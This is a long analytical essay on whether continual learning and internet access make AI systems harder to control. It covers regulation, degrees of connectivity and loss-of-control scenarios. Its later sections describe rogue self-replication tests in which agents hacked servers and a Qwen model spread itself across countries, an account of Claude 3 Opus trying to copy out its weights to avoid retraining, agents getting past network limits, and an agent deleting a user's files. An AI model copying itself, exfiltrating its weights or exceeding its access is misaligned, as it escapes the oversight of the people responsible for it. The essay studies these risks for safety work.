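A simpler safeguard is to test every update before anyone uses it, as Cursor does with Composer. This suits a shared model, which needs only one round of tests per update. With 10,000 separate copies, each updated daily, the developer would have to test 3.65 million updates a year. If the tests stopped nine in ten of the dangerous updates, crossings would fall from about 36 a year to about four. But if the tests also stopped 1% of the harmless updates, there would be about 36,500 false alarms a year, more than 1,000 for each crossing prevented, and few people would keep reading the alarms carefully.

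Thorough tests also take time. If an outside evaluation takes three weeks, customers always use a version that is at least three weeks old, which would hardly matter for most work. A company could also let a system learn freely on its own premises and release a frozen snapshot every few months. Customers would be about as safe as with any other frozen system. But the freely learning system would still be running inside the company, perhaps with access to the company's code and with fewer outsiders watching.

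The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests bounding updates, automatically retesting a deployed model if it drifts too far, logging what it learns, and separating the parts that hold safety behaviour from the parts that learn. It acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed. To limit changes in behaviour rather than in weights, a developer could run the tested version alongside the learning one and hand the task back to the tested version whenever their answers differed too much. This would roughly double the computing needed and block some useful learning, which also makes the answers differ.

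To make updates reversible, the developer has to store old versions and know which one to restore. Identifying the right version is difficult if a fault appears months after the update that caused it. The developer can reduce the problem by applying an update only after a monitor has approved the work that the system learned from.

All these safeguards need tests that are easy enough to repeat. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that if researchers knew which 50 internal features of a model produced its refusals, they could check those 50 after every batch of updates and test the model on far fewer harmful requests. However, current methods for finding such features assume that the model doesn't change. Chan suggests consistency tests, which don't require anyone to know the right answer. For example, a self-driving car should obey the traffic laws equally well by day and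 by night, even after the laws change. The accountant should likewise handle a discrepancy the same way whether or not the owner is likely to see it. Chan thinks such tests probably won't be enough on their own.

Storing every lasting lesson as readable text makes most of this easier, since a second model can read the notes each night and anyone can restore an earlier version. The drawback is that a system can't learn what it can't write down. If Byrnes is right, such a system couldn't invent a new science, but the limit should matter little for work like accounting. For ordinary work, readable memory looks like the best trade-off among these proposals, provided that the notes are short enough to check and contain the lessons that affect the system's behaviour.

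### Europe's rules for systems that learn

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, covers systems that learn after release. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". *Recital 12*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes adaptiveness as self-learning that lets a system change while in use. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), Commission guidelines treat adaptiveness as optional, so the Act also covers systems that do not learn after release.

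The specific rules on learning apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. A later change counts as a substantial modification, and requires a new assessment, if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Under Article 43(4), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the provider must have assessed them during the conformity assessment.

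Article 15(4), also on Mishcon de Reya's site, requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risk of biased feedback loops as far as possible. For example, if a recruiting tool learns from a company's past hires, and the company mostly hires people the tool recommends, a bias in its first recommendations becomes part of the data behind its later ones. Providers must also monitor their systems in use, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX* presents as a way to deal sooner with risks from systems that keep learning.

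Even a planned change to one system can make others less reliable. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a hypothetical hospital where one system rates patients' surgical risk. Two others use the rating to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set the sensitivity of ward alarms. The maker of the rating system recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and its ratings for elderly patients improve. This probably isn't a substantial modification under the Act. But the other systems now receive ratings unlike those in their own tests, so the alarms may become less reliable although nobody has changed them.

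These high-risk rules don't yet bind anyone. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable, after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The National Law Review reported that month that the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

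### Planned changes to medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration has more experience with approving changes in advance. In 2022 Congress confirmed that the agency could approve a medical device together with a predetermined change control plan, and in December 2024 the agency published final guidance on such plans for AI software. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will retrain the software and test and release each change, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Under the guidance, a plan can also include changes that the software makes automatically.

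Suppose a program looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, but require the manufacturer to restore the old version if the retrained one finds fewer than 95% of the cases in a fixed test set. This is practical because the program has one job and its manufacturer can list the ways it should improve.

### Which rules would reach a general-purpose model

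A similar plan for a general-purpose model would have to cover whatever it might learn from millions of people doing unrelated work. The FDA's rules apply to such a model only if somebody markets it for a medical purpose that makes it a device. The EU's high-risk rules apply if a company adapts it for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, in which case the company takes on the provider's duties. Otherwise, CERRE points out, a general-purpose system has no conformity assessment, so there is no approved baseline to compare it with. It is also unclear who is responsible when an agent takes up a high-risk task that nobody gave it.

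The EU rules most likely to cover a general-purpose model that updates itself are those for models with systemic risk, which have applied since August 2025. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and their duties continue after release. Under Article 51, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, regulators presume that a model is capable enough for this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

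Mint's columnist warns that small models could become far more capable through continual learning while staying below such thresholds. Wilf-Townsend also expects training compute to become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. The largest models aren't the difficulty, because they exceed the threshold before they meet a single user. But consider a model with 10 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, its training used

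6 × 10 billion × 10 trillion = 6 × 10²³ operations

or about a seventeenth of the threshold. If 10,000 copies each learn from a million tokens a day and pool their lessons, they add about 2.2 × 10²³ operations a year, and would take 43 years to reach it. A single copy would take over 400,000 years. So even if regulators counted all the learning after release, this model would stay below the threshold for its whole working life, however skilled it became.

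The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Recital 111 mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to, and the Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Annex XIII also includes "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks", which describes a self-updating model much better than its training compute does. The Commission could therefore designate such a model, but somebody would have to notice it first, and the dangerous skill might exist in only one copy at one laboratory.

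Liability could cover some of what regulators miss. The Mint column compares developers to electricity companies, whose responsibility ends at the household's meter. Developers would have to build safeguards that survive continual learning, and whoever deployed the model would be strictly liable for harm from what it learned afterwards, however careful they had been. An example from Wilf-Townsend shows how harsh this rule could be. A developer trains a model not to discriminate, and a software company adapts it for insurance. An insurance agent then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against clients through her use of it. The agent caused the change but is probably the least able to detect it. Nobody can yet check the model's weights for her the way an electrician can check a house's wiring. Strict liability would probably push her towards a frozen system, or one that keeps what it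 learns in notes she can read.

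## Whether useful general systems must be connected to the internet

A wholesaler who chooses an AI accountant that doesn't learn still has to decide what the system can access. Step 2 of the argument is that a useful general system must have access to the internet, but "access" is as vague a word as "learning". It covers both a program that looks up exchange rates and one that has its own bank card.

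### Degrees of access

| Degree | What the system can do | The AI accountant's version |
|---|---|---|
| Physical isolation | Nothing beyond its own computer, which has no link to outside networks | The clerk carries invoices in and a list of payments out |
| Stored copy | Search saved web pages on the isolated computer | It consults last month's copy of the tax authority's website |
| Approved destinations | Reach only the addresses on a list | It connects to the tax authority and the firm's bank |
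| Read access | Fetch any public page, but change nothing | It looks up a new supplier before the firm places an order |
| Write access | Also send messages, fill in forms or pay | It files the tax return and pays the haulier |
| Standing agent | Keep running between requests, with its own computer, accounts and money | It chases late payers overnight and buys software it needs |

A developer can combine a list of approved destinations with limits on whether the system can read or write at each one. The accountant might read anything on the tax authority's site, write only to the bank and reach nothing else. Companies already sell such arrangements. When OpenAI announced that it would buy Ona, whose software runs agents inside a customer's own cloud, it promised customers control over what the agents can access and the scope of their credentials.

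Internet access can also differ between training, testing and deployment. A model may learn from a stored collection of web pages and go online only after release, or it may train on the live web and then run on an isolated computer. Disconnecting a model at release does not limit what it could reach during training or testing, and several of the 2026 incidents began during tests.

People and other software can also give a system indirect access to the internet. In March 2023 ChatGPT could not open web pages. *ChatGPT couldn’t access the internet* (Willison, 2023) describes users who gave it a web address, asked for a summary and believed the convincing text it made up. These users could have pasted in the page themselves, and many copied ChatGPT's answers into emails or ran its code. They were doing the clerk's job, which software can also do with nobody watching. If a program uploads the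 accountant's payment file to the bank every night and no one reads the file, the accountant can send money with a few hours' delay, even though its own computer has no connection.

### Where reading ends and writing begins

The line between reading the web and writing to it is harder to draw in practice than it seems. In an early attempt, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-3 model to browse the web using a short menu of text commands. The model could search with Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, scroll, go back, find a phrase, and quote a passage to cite later, but it had no command for typing into a form. When it finished browsing, it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

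The researchers explained that this mattered because a model that could fill in forms could edit Wikipedia and then cite its own edit as a reliable source. If the model did this by chance during reinforcement learning, without being taught to, and the better-looking reference earned a higher reward, training would probably reinforce the behavior.

Even with its short menu of actions, WebGPT sent information out, because it chose the words of each search sent to Bing. Ordinary read access can send out more. A system that can compose its own web addresses can put a few thousand characters of data into one, and whoever runs the site receives them. WebGPT couldn't do this because it could only follow existing links. But opening an existing link can also trigger an action. If a haulier's email contains a link that confirms a delivery, the accountant may confirm the delivery just by looking at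 the page. Web standards discourage this design, but not every site complies, so whether read access is limited to reading depends partly on sites the developer doesn't control.

Nakano and colleagues judged the risk from WebGPT very low because the model had few ways to affect anything and was far too weak to find others. They added that giving more capable models web access, even in training, should require stronger evidence that it is safe.

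In 2022 AI safety researchers argued about the project. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed that connecting GPT-3 to the web was not dangerous in itself, but he objected to the direction of the work. He argued that training on the live web rewards a model for taking initiative and is hard to supervise because the side effects are permanent. He expected the work to encourage others to do the same with stronger models.

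Jacob Hilton, who led the project, had already argued in reply to a similar worry that models need less access to do harm as they improve. Only very tight restrictions would then give much protection, he said, and those would greatly hinder research. He preferred to find the risks while the stakes were low, though he thought people should pause before training models on tasks that require real side effects. Habryka answered that if a little access is enough for harm, access should be restricted more. He also thought that even looser limits would help somewhat, by making it harder for a model to learn how the outside world works and how to manipulate people.

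Paul Christiano thought that banning browsing would make AI only slightly safer but much less useful, and that a slightly weaker model with more access would be a better choice. He also thought that an AI able to cause a catastrophe with an internet connection could very probably cause one without it.

Habryka's reasoning is stronger than Hilton's. Hilton's premise, if true, makes strict isolation more valuable as models improve, and the cost to research is a separate matter that may or may not outweigh that value. Habryka also correctly forecast the direction of the field, but it is doubtful that WebGPT was responsible. Facebook's AI researchers had published a search-assisted model six months earlier, though it was more limited because it received a batch of documents for each query and could not click on anything. With two large companies working on the same idea in the same year, somebody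 would almost certainly have connected a stronger model to the internet before long.

### The case for a connection

Put as strongly as possible, the argument that a useful general system needs a connection goes like this:

1. Much useful work depends on facts that are newer than the model's training.
2. Much of it also ends in an action somewhere else, such as a payment, a booking or a message.
3. Stored copies are too incomplete to supply the facts, and human go-betweens are too slow to supply the actions.
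4. So a system without a connection can't do much of the useful work.

Premises 1 and 2 are hard to deny, as long as "much" isn't read as "all". The argument depends on premise 3, and its two halves need separate treatment.

How quickly a stored copy goes out of date depends on the job. Suppose that one in a thousand of the facts an accountant uses changes each day, and a clerk replaces the copy once a week. The copy is on average three and a half days old, so about 0.35% of its facts are wrong. With monthly replacement, the figure is about 1.5%. Tax rules and suppliers' addresses plausibly change more slowly than this invented rate. Exchange rates change by the minute, so a copy made in the morning is useless by the afternoon.

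Many of the facts that change fastest are also private. The accountant needs today's news far less often than it needs today's bank balance and this morning's invoices, which aren't on the public web. It can get these through a connection to the firm's own bank and inbox, so it needs access to approved destinations but not to the internet at large.

The half of premise 3 about human go-betweens has an older and better defence. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made it in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay directed at Karnofsky's proposal for AI that calculates and leaves the acting to people. Gwern starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about the speed of any process with several steps. If a person takes up a share h of the total time, and the AI's part becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

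1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a payment run takes an hour, with an AI accountant working for 40 minutes and a clerk retyping for 20. If the AI were ten times as fast, its part would take four minutes and the whole run 24. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave the clerk's 20 minutes, so the run could be at most three times as fast as before. As the AI gets faster, the clerk accounts for a larger share of the remaining time, and the owner gains a larger speedup by removing her from the process.

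Gwern adds that people may eventually contribute only errors. In "advanced chess", where people teamed up with chess programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and sometimes the mistake was clicking the wrong square.

The essay also makes the bolder claim that an AI that can act will be more intelligent as well as faster. The same methods that teach a system to act can teach it which data to study, how long to think and when to consult a database or the internet. Gwern offers a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can act when that helps and otherwise behave like the tool. Gwern acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has enough experience to know when acting helps.

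This only partly supports the need for a connection. Most of the examples concern choices inside a computer, such as which part of an image to examine or which examples to train on, and a system can make all of those offline. AlphaZero, for instance, learned board games as an agent without needing the internet. Only the argument about speed bears on outside access, and even there an agent's freedom can be limited. One reader who had worked in high-frequency trading replied that trading programs were among the most autonomous AI systems in use, but that their owners still restricted them to a very narrow set of actions.

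The computer scientist Boaz Barak later gave a different reply. He expected large models that predict static data to supply most of the intelligence, with agents built on top of them. He did not claim that society could get the same economic benefits without agents. His view is compatible with Gwern's argument about speed, and it suggests that a laboratory could develop most of a model's ability offline.

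Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI risk, agreed that an AI which only gives advice, knows little about people and is never connected to the internet would stay contained in most cases. But he thought isolation would fail because the AI's owners would face "immense incentives" to let it do more. A trading firm, for example, gains by reacting faster than its rivals. Armies had already begun to move soldiers from approving each shot to supervising weapons that fire by themselves. Sotala also cited the economist James Miller's point that someone who is dying, or losing a war, might rationally release an AI they knew to be dangerous.

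Sotala's argument and much of Gwern's are about adoption. They give good reasons to expect that somebody will connect the accountant to the internet, but they don't show that it needs a connection to keep the books. Gwern also lists things that could slow adoption, including regulation and the fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing together. Isolation protects everyone only if everyone uses it, and Sotala doubted that they would.

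### Scores with and without tools

The most direct way to measure what internet access adds is to test the same model with and without it. WebGPT provides an early but imperfect comparison. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its best version gave true answers 75% of the time, and answers that were both true and informative 54% of the time. It did better than GPT-3, which with one prompt answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions. But WebGPT had also trained on thousands of human demonstrations and comparisons, and it chose its best answer from 64 attempts, so access explains only part of the gain.

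Companies now often publish scores for the same model with and without tools. The kind of tool matters, because running code requires only a computer, but searching also requires a body of information to search.

| Model and test | Without tools | With tools | Tools allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest | 95% | 100% | Running code |
| GPT-4o on SimpleQA, short factual questions | 38% | 90% | Web search |
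| Gemini 3.1 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam | 44% | 51% | Search and running code |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam | 40% | 53% | Search, fetching pages and running code |
| GPT-4o on BrowseComp | 0.6% | 1.9% | Browsing |

The two results on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of about 2,500 expert-level questions, are from early 2026, and Google and Anthropic have both released stronger models since. Web access and running code together raised the scores by 7 and 13 percentage points, but the results don't show how much each contributed. The contest result shows that code alone can help. Both companies also blocked websites likely to contain the exam's answers, which was sensible but makes the open web look slightly less useful than it is.

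GPT-4o gained far more on SimpleQA, where search was the only tool. The test suits search well because it consists of questions with short answers that people had already found online. OpenAI had also specially trained the version that could search, so the two models weren't quite identical.

OpenAI wrote the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp so that the answers would be very hard to find on the web but easy to check. Browsing barely helped GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1, a better reasoner, scored 9.9% without browsing, and Deep Research, an agent OpenAI had trained for long searches, scored 51.5%. On this test, web access helped little unless the model could use it well. BrowseComp measures whether an agent can find obscure pages, but not how many jobs require that.

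All these tests also use questions whose answers don't change from month to month. A good enough archive of the web, saved on the same computer before the test, could therefore supply nearly everything that live search did. The gains from search are evidence that models lack information, but hardly evidence that they need a live connection.

Small models show the same pattern. Willison (2025) linked to a video of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, running on a phone. OpenAI claimed that it performed about as well on common benchmarks as the company's earlier reasoning model o3-mini. In OpenAI's own tests on SimpleQA, however, it answered under 7% of questions correctly and about 91% wrongly when it couldn't look anything up. The model reasons well despite knowing few facts. The text of English Wikipedia compresses to roughly 25 gigabytes, which would fit on the same phone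 for the model to search offline.

### Systems that work without the internet

Governments have bought isolated models for their most important work. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had installed GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a network cut off from the internet, after 18 months of work. The model could read the files analysts gave it but did not learn from them. Microsoft expected about 10,000 people to have access.

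Anthropic followed in June 2025 with Claude Gov, a set of models for agencies that handle classified information. That August, Google made its Gemini models generally available on hardware that customers can run with no outside connection. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the US Defense Department's classified networks. These customers could afford many alternatives, but they still wanted AI under restrictions that would make it nearly useless if the argument were right.

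Keeping a model on a classified network without internet access has drawbacks. An analyst who asks about this morning's events gets an answer only if someone has transferred the news to that network. New models arrive late because the agency has to approve and install each one. The developer also sees less of how people use the model, so it may be slower to notice faults.

These deployments are good evidence that people can do without the internet as a source of information, but weaker evidence about whether they can do without connections that let an AI act. A classified network can connect thousands of people and have its own email, databases and planning software. For an intelligence agency, such a network contains most of what it wants to affect. An agent on the network might have no route to the public internet and still be able to send orders or delete records.

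The case for an internet connection is weakest in mathematics. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and former medallists graded its proofs at 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Research also requires knowing what others have already proved, but past papers and proof-checking software fit on a local disk, and theorems don't go out of date. A system doing mathematical research would need a connection mainly to check whether someone else had recently published the same result.

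Programming requires internet access only for some tasks. OpenAI released Codex, its cloud-based coding agent, in May 2025 with no internet access while it worked on a task. A setup script first copied in the project and installed the libraries it needed, and then the connection closed. Codex was useful in that form, but within three weeks OpenAI let users turn access on because some work required it, such as installing a new library halfway through a task or running tests that call an outside service. Access stayed off by default, and users could restrict it to approved sites and to the kinds of request that normally fetch data without changing anything.

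Codex did useful work offline, and customers asked for more access as soon as they had it. The extra access they needed was quite narrow. Most programmers who want an agent to install a library want it to reach a handful of well-known sites, and a local mirror of those sites would meet much of the demand. OpenAI writes in a description of its developer tools that a computer environment lets a model run services, request data and produce spreadsheets or reports. Of these, only requests to outside services need the internet, though OpenAI also lists safe network access among the practical problems developers face.

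### Agents with computers and money of their own

Since September 2026, companies have been selling the most connected kind of system to ordinary consumers. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a personal agent that runs on its own cloud computer, with its own browser, and keeps working after the user closes the app. It can fill in forms, book travel, negotiate a bill and pay with a single-use card number. Within weeks, OpenAI released Dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026).

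Neither product gives its agent unlimited write access. When nobody has given a Dot a task, it looks for useful things to do through read-only connections, so it can't send a message on its own initiative. A Dot's users can also set rules that allow an action, require approval for it or block it. Muse's users decide whether it can send email or only read it. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something, and a separate agent, the Sentinel, has to approve everything that Muse sends to the internet. Both companies therefore separate read access from write access, as WebGPT did, and let users adjust what the agent may do.

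Everyday errands can blur the line between reading and writing online. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* describes a Dot that compares dinners by filling a basket at several delivery services, adding estimated tax and a tip, and sending the user the totals. The Dot has to fill the baskets because the services calculate an exact price only once a basket exists. Filling one changes data on someone else's computer, though the change is harmless and anyone can undo it. A strict ban on writing would therefore block this errand, but a ban on spending would not.

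The approval step also changes the calculation for the clerk. Suppose the accountant prepares the payments and the clerk approves the list in two minutes instead of retyping it in 20. With the faster accountant, the run takes six minutes, ten times as fast as the original hour. Removing the clerk would save only another two minutes, so most of the gain in speed comes from letting the system act, and relatively little from letting it act without approval. This works as long as she reads the list. Gwern predicted that people check less as they come to trust a system, and cited signs that operational pressure was turning the human operators of US military drones into rubber stamps. The same could happen to a clerk who approves forty payments a day and has never found a bad one.

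Customers seem to want these agents. Muse quickly became the most downloaded app in both main US app stores and still was when Meta released a new model in October, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’*. That fits the explanation in If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a companion page to a book that warns against building superhuman AI, that laboratories make agents because users want them and the business case is good. But downloads are a poor measure of need, because Muse is free for most uses and people download things out of curiosity.

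The companies have also been widening access. At launch, a Dot could use its owner's computer only with explicit permission. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reported that by November users could connect several of their own computers to one Dot and choose which it used for each task. OpenAI gave reasonable examples, such as testing an app on a second Mac. Each such step slightly increases both the agent's usefulness and the damage it could do.

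Other businesses have resisted agents. Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its website shortly after the launch. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that the restaurant-booking service Resy will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Gwern's essay didn't list this resistance among the things that might slow the spread of agents, but it may matter more than several that the essay did list, because sites can limit how useful an agent's connection is. Axios also reported that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, had given an agent called OpenClaw access to her email, after which it deleted files from her Mac. In that case, an agent that could only read would have been more useful to her.

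Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in the same Financial Times report that AI systems could do advanced mathematics before any of them could reliably handle customer support for everyone. This weakens the claim that usefulness depends on access. Much customer support work requires a connection, but the obstacle is a lack of what Zuckerberg called common sense, which can make an agent fail even when it has all the access it needs to a company's orders and refunds.

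### Information and action

The claim that a useful general system needs the internet to get information is mostly false. A model with a large stored library can do mathematics, most programming and a good deal of analysis, and intelligence agencies already use isolated models for important work. An AI accountant needs fresh data from the bank and the tax authority, but it can get this from a short list of approved destinations. Live access to the whole web is hard to replace only when nobody can predict which facts the work will need and those facts change within days. This is true for a journalist's assistant and for a system that defends a company against new computer attacks. For other work, live search is cheaper and more convenient than maintaining a good archive, which is probably why nearly every product has it.

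A useful general system does need a connection to take actions, but most tasks require only limited access. Paying a supplier, for example, requires access to a bank. A person can make the payment, though relying on one becomes a greater drawback as the AI gets faster, and a system meant to replace the clerk must be able to pay by itself. But that system needs write access to only one bank account, perhaps with a daily limit and a person's approval. It doesn't need to be able to open new accounts, rent computers or write to strangers. Only a product that promises to run any errand needs such broad access, and even Muse and Dots ask permission for errands that cost money.

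## Which loss-of-control scenarios depend on a connection

If the AI accountant empties the firm's bank account but the owner can still switch the AI off, he has not lost control of it. Several more things would have to go wrong before he did, and cutting the internet connection prevents only some of them.

### Seven steps

Accounts of how people could lose control of an AI combine some or all of the steps in this table. A connection here means a link to any computer other than the system's own, over the internet or a company's internal network.

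| Step | Does it need a connection? | Does it need continual learning? |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful aim | No, because training can produce one before release | No, though learning can produce one later |
| An unobserved opportunity | No, only a moment when nobody checks | No, though memory helps a system recognise such moments |
| Reach beyond the assigned computers | Yes, unless people carry its output | No |
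| Money and computing power | Yes, unless people supply them | Not strictly, but running a business takes memory |
| Copies or successors | Yes for copies on other machines, no for notes to its own later sessions | No for copies, yes for notes |
| Survival of attempts to stop it | Usually, because copies elsewhere are the main protection | No, though learning helps it adapt to countermeasures |
| Large-scale harm | Yes, unless people act on its output | No |

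A frozen, isolated accountant can therefore have a harmful aim and hide a discrepancy whenever the day's documents suggest that nobody will look. Memory would make it better at this. If the clerk never checks payments under £50, a system that keeps notes could work this out within a few weeks, while a frozen one would have to guess again each day.

Freezing also does little to restrain a system that has escaped. The accountant forgets its day because the software around the model discards each session. An agent that reached a computer it controlled could run different software, keep notes and perhaps retrain its own weights. Developers who rely on freezing therefore also have to prevent escape. Isolation doesn't depend on freezing in the same way, because a system that learns on a sealed machine still has no route out.

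Blocking a step prevents only the scenarios that need it, and the four scenarios below need quite different steps.

### An agent that copies itself

In 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described a threat called rogue replication, in which agents acquire their own resources and evade shutdown. The accountant might copy itself to a rented server, pay the rent by keeping other firms' books under a false name, and then rent a second server. It would need all seven steps to do serious damage this way.

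Physical isolation stops this scenario at the point where the accountant has to reach another machine. Restricting its connections to a list of approved destinations also stops it if the restriction holds, though agents got past their network limits several times in 2026. Freezing the accountant does little to prevent the scenario, because a copy of a frozen system works as well as the original.

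Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have tested the skills separately. Their test suite, *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025), contains 86 tasks in 20 groups, which cover getting resources, obtaining a model's weights, running them on new computers and staying there. The five models they tested could rent cloud computers and extract weights protected by simple security, but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping a copy running for long.

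Scores have risen quickly. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 groups of tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still judged that models were unlikely to replicate under real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. For example, a model with a 60% chance at each of four stages, and one attempt at each, would complete all four with probability

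0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

An agent would do better than this if it could retry, and worse if it met real defences. The tests are more useful for ruling out replication than for predicting it. AISI explains that a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate, but one that can do them all might still fail to combine them.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told agents to break into a test server and set up a working copy of a model there. Some of the agents ran on Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download.

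| Model | Success when it attempted the task | Success over all runs, including refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The middle column measures ability better, since a model with a harmful aim of its own wouldn't refuse. But the Claude and GPT agents copied a Qwen model because they couldn't reach their own weights, which were on their developers' servers. Their scores therefore show that they could install somebody else's model on a machine they had broken into, but not that they could escape.

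Qwen3.6-27B copied itself. In a separate trial, it started on a machine in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy attacking the next machine. The spread took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

The researchers had made the targets easy. Each had one simple flaw, no extra defences and the expensive processors a large model needs. The instructions also named the target. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines on the real internet would probably be the main obstacle. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reported similar doubts from other experts, one of whom compared the test environments to soft jelly.

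Whether copies would spread depends on how many new ones each makes before somebody shuts it down. If a copy makes one attempt an hour, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the copy lasts t hours, it makes on average

R = p × t

new copies. The population grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If copies lasted that long, t would be 240, and a success rate of just over 0.4% would be enough for growth. If defenders found each copy within two hours, the rate would have to exceed 50%. Fast detection therefore matters about as much as strong locks. The formula assumes that there is always another vulnerable machine to attack, and p would fall sharply once the easy ones ran out. For a system with no connection, p is zero however long it runs.

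None of this shows that a model would try to self-replicate. AISI had found no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025, but models have made attempts under particular conditions. Greenblatt and colleagues reported in 2024 that Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after they trained it on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate was 0.5% in the comparison trials.

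Companies have given replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy once listed it as a reason to apply stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay releases. The timing is odd, because success in Palisade's test rose from 6% to 81% between Claude models released nine months apart.

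### Copying without the weights

An agent may be able to spread without copying its model's weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 post by Egg Syntax, is about agents like OpenClaw, which consist of free software, an outside model and a few text files that set the agent's character and aims. The text files total about 50 kilobytes. The largest Qwen model in Palisade's tests takes up about 119 gigabytes, over two million times as much. Over a slow home connection, the files would upload in a fraction of a second, but the model would take more than a day.

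Such an agent depends on other people's services, which gives defenders several ways to stop it. Hosting companies can close its server, the model's provider can refuse its requests, and payment companies can cut off its money. Defenders can also exploit flaws in the agent's own software. These measures are least effective against an agent that pays in cryptocurrency, uses a freely downloadable model and runs on a network with no central operator. Egg Syntax expects such agents to cause harm like that of computer viruses, such as scams and spam, and considers stolen weights a much greater danger. A model able to steal its own weights might also be able to take over, whereas copying a few text files takes little skill.

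This route also doesn't require a harmful aim at the start. If copies edit their files and some edits make an agent spread faster, agents with those edits will become more common, even if no person or agent intended that.

Readable notes make a system easier to supervise, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* acknowledges that they also make what the system has learned easier to copy. Isolating the system removes most of this disadvantage because its notes cannot be sent over a network.

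It is less clear how much of an agent its text files capture. When users of GPT-4o tried to move their "spiral personas" to other models by pasting in old conversations, they often got a different character. The *Persona self-replication experiment*, from April 2026, tested whether such a persona could transfer more faithfully with help. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 assisting, the persona specified what a successor should preserve. The researchers used the specification to generate 50 conversations and fine-tuned an ordinary GPT-4o on them. The original then tried to pick out its own answers from pairs that each included one from the copy. It was right 29 times out of 50, close to chance. Against a copy on Llama, a different company's model, it was right 26 times.

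In those trials, both copies were also given the persona's written instructions. Without them, the original told itself apart from the GPT-4o copy 49 times in 50, so much of the resemblance still depended on the text. People had also built the training procedure, and the test relied on the persona's own judgement. Even so, an agent that can arrange some fine-tuning probably depends less on one company's model. That matters because the spread of spiral personas ended when OpenAI trained its models against them and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI could do this because it controlled both the weights and the hardware.

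A system might also build a successor from scratch. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) studied models that write the program and training data for their own offspring, mostly using tiny models with between 10,000 and 1.2 million weights. Unlike exact copies, offspring trained this way can differ from their parent, and selection can act on those differences. The parent needs computers to train its offspring on, but they don't have to be connected to the internet.

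### Sabotage inside the developing company

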